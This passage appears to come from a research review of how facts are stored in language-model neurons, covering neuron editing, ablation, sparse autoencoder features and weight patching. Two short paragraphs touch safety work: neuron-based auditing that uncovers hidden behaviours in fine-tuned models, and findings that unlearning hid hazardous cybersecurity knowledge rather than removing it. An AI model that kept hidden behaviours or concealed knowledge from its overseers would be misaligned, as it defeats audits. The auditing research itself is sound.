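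An editing method can also work well without a score that depends on the answer. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) picks neurons by their activation values when making many edits in a row, and reports much better results than existing methods that modify a model's parameters. In Pan and colleagues' tests, editing gradient-based knowledge neurons had a success rate of 21.3% on LLaMA-2, below the unedited model's 27.0%. The cause could be the editing rule, which adds scaled word embeddings to the weights, rather than the choice of neurons.

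### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap tested how many neurons a fact depends on by switching neurons off. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as following several interpretable paths. A list of high-scoring neurons is therefore useful for seeing which concepts contribute to an answer, even if no neuron on the list stores the fact.

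This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which found single neurons whose suppression makes a model lose its facts about an entity. Many other neurons could store those facts, and retrieving them could depend on one neuron that identifies the entity.

Some researchers conclude that neurons are the wrong unit for studying facts. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders in two Gemma-2 models. Ablating one feature of the residual stream after a feed-forward layer cut the answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron. The comparison gives features an advantage, because the residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers. Ablating a feature also replaces the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and reconstruction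 errors may cause some of the drop.

They also selected neurons and features associated with five relations, then varied the share of input facts that involved those relations from 0% to 100%. The features' activations rose with the share. The neurons were active even at 0%, and their average activation changed little. This suggests that the neurons respond to unrelated facts, but the test doesn't measure what they write. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron would look just as unselective by this test, even though it adds the same name each time.

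Neurons can be useful without storing anything in particular. For safety applications, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and Jacobian-lens readouts. These neurons required no labelled data and usually picked out harmful text more reliably than searches for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples mostly did better still. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For this, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

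The difference between influence and storage matters for removing dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A drop in accuracy, whether from training or from ablating high-scoring neurons, is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

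### Patching weights instead of activations

Distinguishing a lookup neuron from a word neuron requires intervening on what training changed. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a base model and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. They copy one neuron's gate, linear and output vectors from the tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt, and check how much of the tuned model's behaviour appears.

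They measure this inside the model. For an instruction such as writing in capital letters, they average the difference it makes to the tuned model's residual stream at a chosen layer. Let $F$ be the similarity between this average and the stream on a given prompt. The score of neuron $k$ is

$$E_k = \frac{F(\text{base with } k \text{ from tuned}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})},$$

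averaged over prompts. A score of 0.1 means that the neuron's tuned weights restore a tenth of the difference.

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that the early neurons supply. When they traced the inputs of the top 20 heads back to neurons, on average about half of those neurons were also on the weight-patching list, compared with an average of 35% over six tasks.

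A static score would probably miss most of these early neurons because their projections onto the vocabulary were abstract, unlike the readable projections of later neurons. The neurons' input vectors were also more useful than their output vectors for locating the change. Dar and colleagues' experiment with film reviews gave a similar result. Training may often work by changing when a neuron is active, which its readout can't show.

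Weight patching every neuron takes a lot of computation. On three consumer graphics cards, it took 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for one with 13 billion. A gradient approximation took 6 seconds for the smaller model, where its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact list by 80%, and 28 seconds for the larger one, where the overlap was 49%. Patching one neuron at a time may also miss the effects of groups, since removing a small set of the early neurons could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for it.

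Sun and colleagues tested the method on instructions, not facts. To test it on a fact, one could train a copy of a model on a single new fact and patch the copy's neurons back into the original. This would show where fine-tuning stored the fact, which might not be where pretraining stores facts. The method could first be checked on Chang and colleagues' benchmark, where the location is known because they trained only chosen neurons to memorise a sentence.
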